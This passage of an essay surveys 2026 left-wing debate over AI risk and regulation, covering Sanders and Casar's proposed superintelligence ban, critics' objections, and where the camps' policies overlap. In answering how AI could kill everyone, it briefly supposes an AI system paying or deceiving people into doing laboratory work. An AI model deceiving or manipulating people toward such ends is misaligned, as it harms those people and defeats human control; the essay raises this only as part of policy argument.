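The critics are right to give little weight to AI executives' public warnings of danger, because warning is useful even to executives who don't believe the danger is serious. As an invented example, suppose there is a 50 percent chance that an executive believes it is. Executives who believe it warn the public 80 percent of the time, and those who don't do so 60 percent of the time. A warning then raises the chance that the executive believes the danger is serious only from 50 to 57 percent.

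The same arithmetic gives a very different answer for people who lose something by speaking out. If 5 percent of worried employees resign in public, and only 0.5 percent of unworried ones do, a public resignation raises the chance that an employee is sincerely worried from 50 to 91 percent. Coxon left the industry, and Joe Benton, who had worked on safety at Anthropic, left to "hold AI companies accountable." OpenAI fired three employees in October, and *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) quotes one who believed the reason was putting safety above the company's interests. The critics should recognize this kind of evidence, since Gebru became a more credible witness against Google after losing her job there.

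Other warnings come from people who aren't selling AI. In *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk*, an essay for the left-wing magazine Jacobin, Phillips (2026) mentions Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, who has warned that AI could endanger the banking system. This supports only the weaker claim that AI could do very large-scale damage, since Bailey wasn't predicting extinction.

No single motive explains all these people. They can be sincere and still be wrong, because people who work together often come to share the same mistakes. Amodei's motives don't show whether AI could escape human control, but they matter a great deal in deciding whether to let him write the law.

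### Sanders and his critics on the left

Senator Bernie Sanders has long attacked billionaires, and by the spring of 2026 he was also warning about human extinction from AI. At a Senate event that April, he said that "the richest, most powerful people in the world" were building a runaway train with no brakes. Sanders links the two fears because he both distrusts the owners of AI and doubts that they can control it.

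In September he and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced plans for a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. It would also pause advanced AI development until the United States had a strict safety regime, and direct the government to seek international treaties. Reason wrote in November that the bill also covers systems with certain "precursor" traits and would therefore criminalize AI that people already use. By November Casar was prioritizing a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.

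Bender, Hanna and their guest Nathalie Maréchal had attacked Sanders's turn in May, before the bill existed. They objected to his allies. Maréchal accused him of assuming that "the enemy of my enemy is my friend," since effective altruists also quarrel with the tech industry's right wing. She said effective altruists were pouring money into congressional primaries, fellowships and think tanks, which made it easy for people in Washington to agree with them. The three did not think Sanders had forgotten workers. Maréchal had attended his press conference with unions for nurses, teachers, flight attendants and auto workers, and thought it was very good.

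The warning about money is fair, although the industry's own committees were spending heavily on the other side. It gives progressives a reason to check what they are agreeing to, though they may still be right to agree.

Bender also objected to Sanders's comparison with nuclear treaties. She argued that in those treaties governments made promises about their own weapons, whereas an AI treaty would require them to make promises about private companies. AI would be harder to inspect than nerve gas, but governments have made promises about private companies before. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires them to control what their chemical companies make and allows inspectors to visit private factories.

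According to Blockchain News, Gebru objected that talk of doom promotes AI companies even when the speaker is attacking them, because it makes their products sound godlike. This is the charge of criti-hype, and it doesn't fit a ban well. If Congress banned superintelligence and the technology turned out to be imaginary, the companies would have gained some free publicity but could no longer legally promise investors that they were building it.

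Coxon's resignation intensified the argument. The British socialist writer Richard Seymour called AI risk "100 percent bullshit." Nathan Robinson, who publishes a left-wing magazine, asked how AI would actually kill everyone, and whether a robot would have to set up a secret laboratory. His question is reasonable, and people who predict extinction often answer it vaguely. A partial answer is that an AI system could get people to do the laboratory work by paying or deceiving them. That explains how an attack might begin, but killing everyone would be far harder.

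Phillips replied to them both. He admits that the left has good reasons for suspicion, since Silicon Valley also promised that cryptocurrency and the metaverse would change the world. People have also predicted many disasters that never came, from overpopulation to tiny black holes at the Large Hadron Collider. But he points out that the boy who cried wolf lived in a place with wolves, so even after several false alarms it is sensible to go and look. Phillips asks his readers to accept only that AI may be far more dangerous than people who talk about criti-hype admit, not that extinction is likely.

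Phillips's argument is strong against Seymour, who judged the warning by who gave it, but weaker against a critic like Heidy Khlaaf, who has looked at the evidence and thinks bad engineering explains it. He also treats "the left" as more divided than it may be. Many people who oppose a data center in their town have no firm opinion about superintelligence.

In October the AI Now Institute and More Perfect Union, a media organization that covers labor, held a People's AI Assembly. The speakers included Khan, the writer Naomi Klein and New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, according to Democracy Now!'s *When the Bubble Bursts* (2026). Klein said that resistance to AI takes many forms but is "really a resistance to oligarch power." People can join a movement on those terms without deciding whether AI could escape human control. Mamdani had campaigned with Sanders, so the two sides of this dispute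 share many supporters.

### What each side would put into law

The two camps' policies overlap more than their arguments do:

| | Critics of corporate power | People who fear losing control of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | Enforce existing law now | Useful, but no help after a catastrophe |
| Compulsory audits | Yes, of company practices as well as models | Yes, with evaluators inside the companies |
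| Licensing | Divided | Mostly in favor |
| Data center limits | To protect water, electricity bills and local control | To slow the training of more powerful AI |
| Bans | Particular uses, such as surveillance wages | Superintelligence, or AI that improves itself |

Both sides want audits that companies can't refuse. In *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, MacCarthy and Beier (2026) treat alignment as an unsolved technical problem, but they reach a similar position to Khlaaf, who blames negligence. MacCarthy and Beier point out that the models in the summer's attacks had not been released. A law that checks models only before they go on sale would therefore have missed those attacks, whether misalignment or negligence caused them.

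The camps could also agree on who should pay evaluators. An evaluator paid by Anthropic has a reason to keep Anthropic happy, even if the contract says the fee doesn't depend on the results. That should worry critics of corporate power as much as people who fear a hidden flaw in the model. Taxing AI companies to pay for evaluators chosen by the government would satisfy both.

They disagree more about liability. If a careless company causes a $50 million loss, a court can make it pay, which gives other companies a reason to be careful. But a company can't pay in full for a disaster that costs more than it is worth, and after an extinction nobody would be left to bring a case. People who take that possibility seriously want the government to be able to stop a model before it causes such a disaster.

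Licensing also splits the critics. Khlaaf wants rules as strict as those for nuclear power, where nobody may run a reactor without a license. Teachout distrusts a regulator that deals only with AI, because a small agency that works mostly with five companies may adopt their views. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* that old laws are not enough. They compare laws written for other industries to hasty software patches, which make every later repair more expensive. They want Congress to create an expert agency, and they argue that AI can't be separated from the markets for data, cloud computing, search engines and app stores. An agency that covered those markets could partly answer Teachout's objection, because its officials would deal with far more than five companies.

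In December 2025, Sanders called for a national moratorium on new data centers. Limits on data centers seem to unite people who fear superintelligence with people who object to the local effects, but the coalition could split over particular projects. If a company built a data center in a remote desert, powered it with its own solar panels and recycled the water, its few neighbors would have little to complain about. People who fear superintelligence would be as worried as before, because the chips would be the same. They would have no such reason to oppose a data center that only stores video for a streaming service, though its neighbors might object if it raised their electricity bills.

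A ban on surveillance wages and a ban on superintelligence would barely overlap. The wage ban would not delay the next AI model, but it would protect a nurse from an app that sets her pay by guessing how badly she needs the money, which a ban on superintelligence would not do. Congress could pass both, but a movement that can win only one fight a year has to choose between them.

They disagree most sharply about antitrust law. Suppose the three leading AI companies agreed to hold back their next models for a year. To Amodei, this would give them time to make AI safer. An antitrust lawyer would see competitors agreeing to restrict supply, which usually lets them charge more for what they already sell. The delay might have both effects. If Congress set the limit itself, as Sanders and Casar propose, the companies would need neither an agreement nor an exemption from antitrust law.
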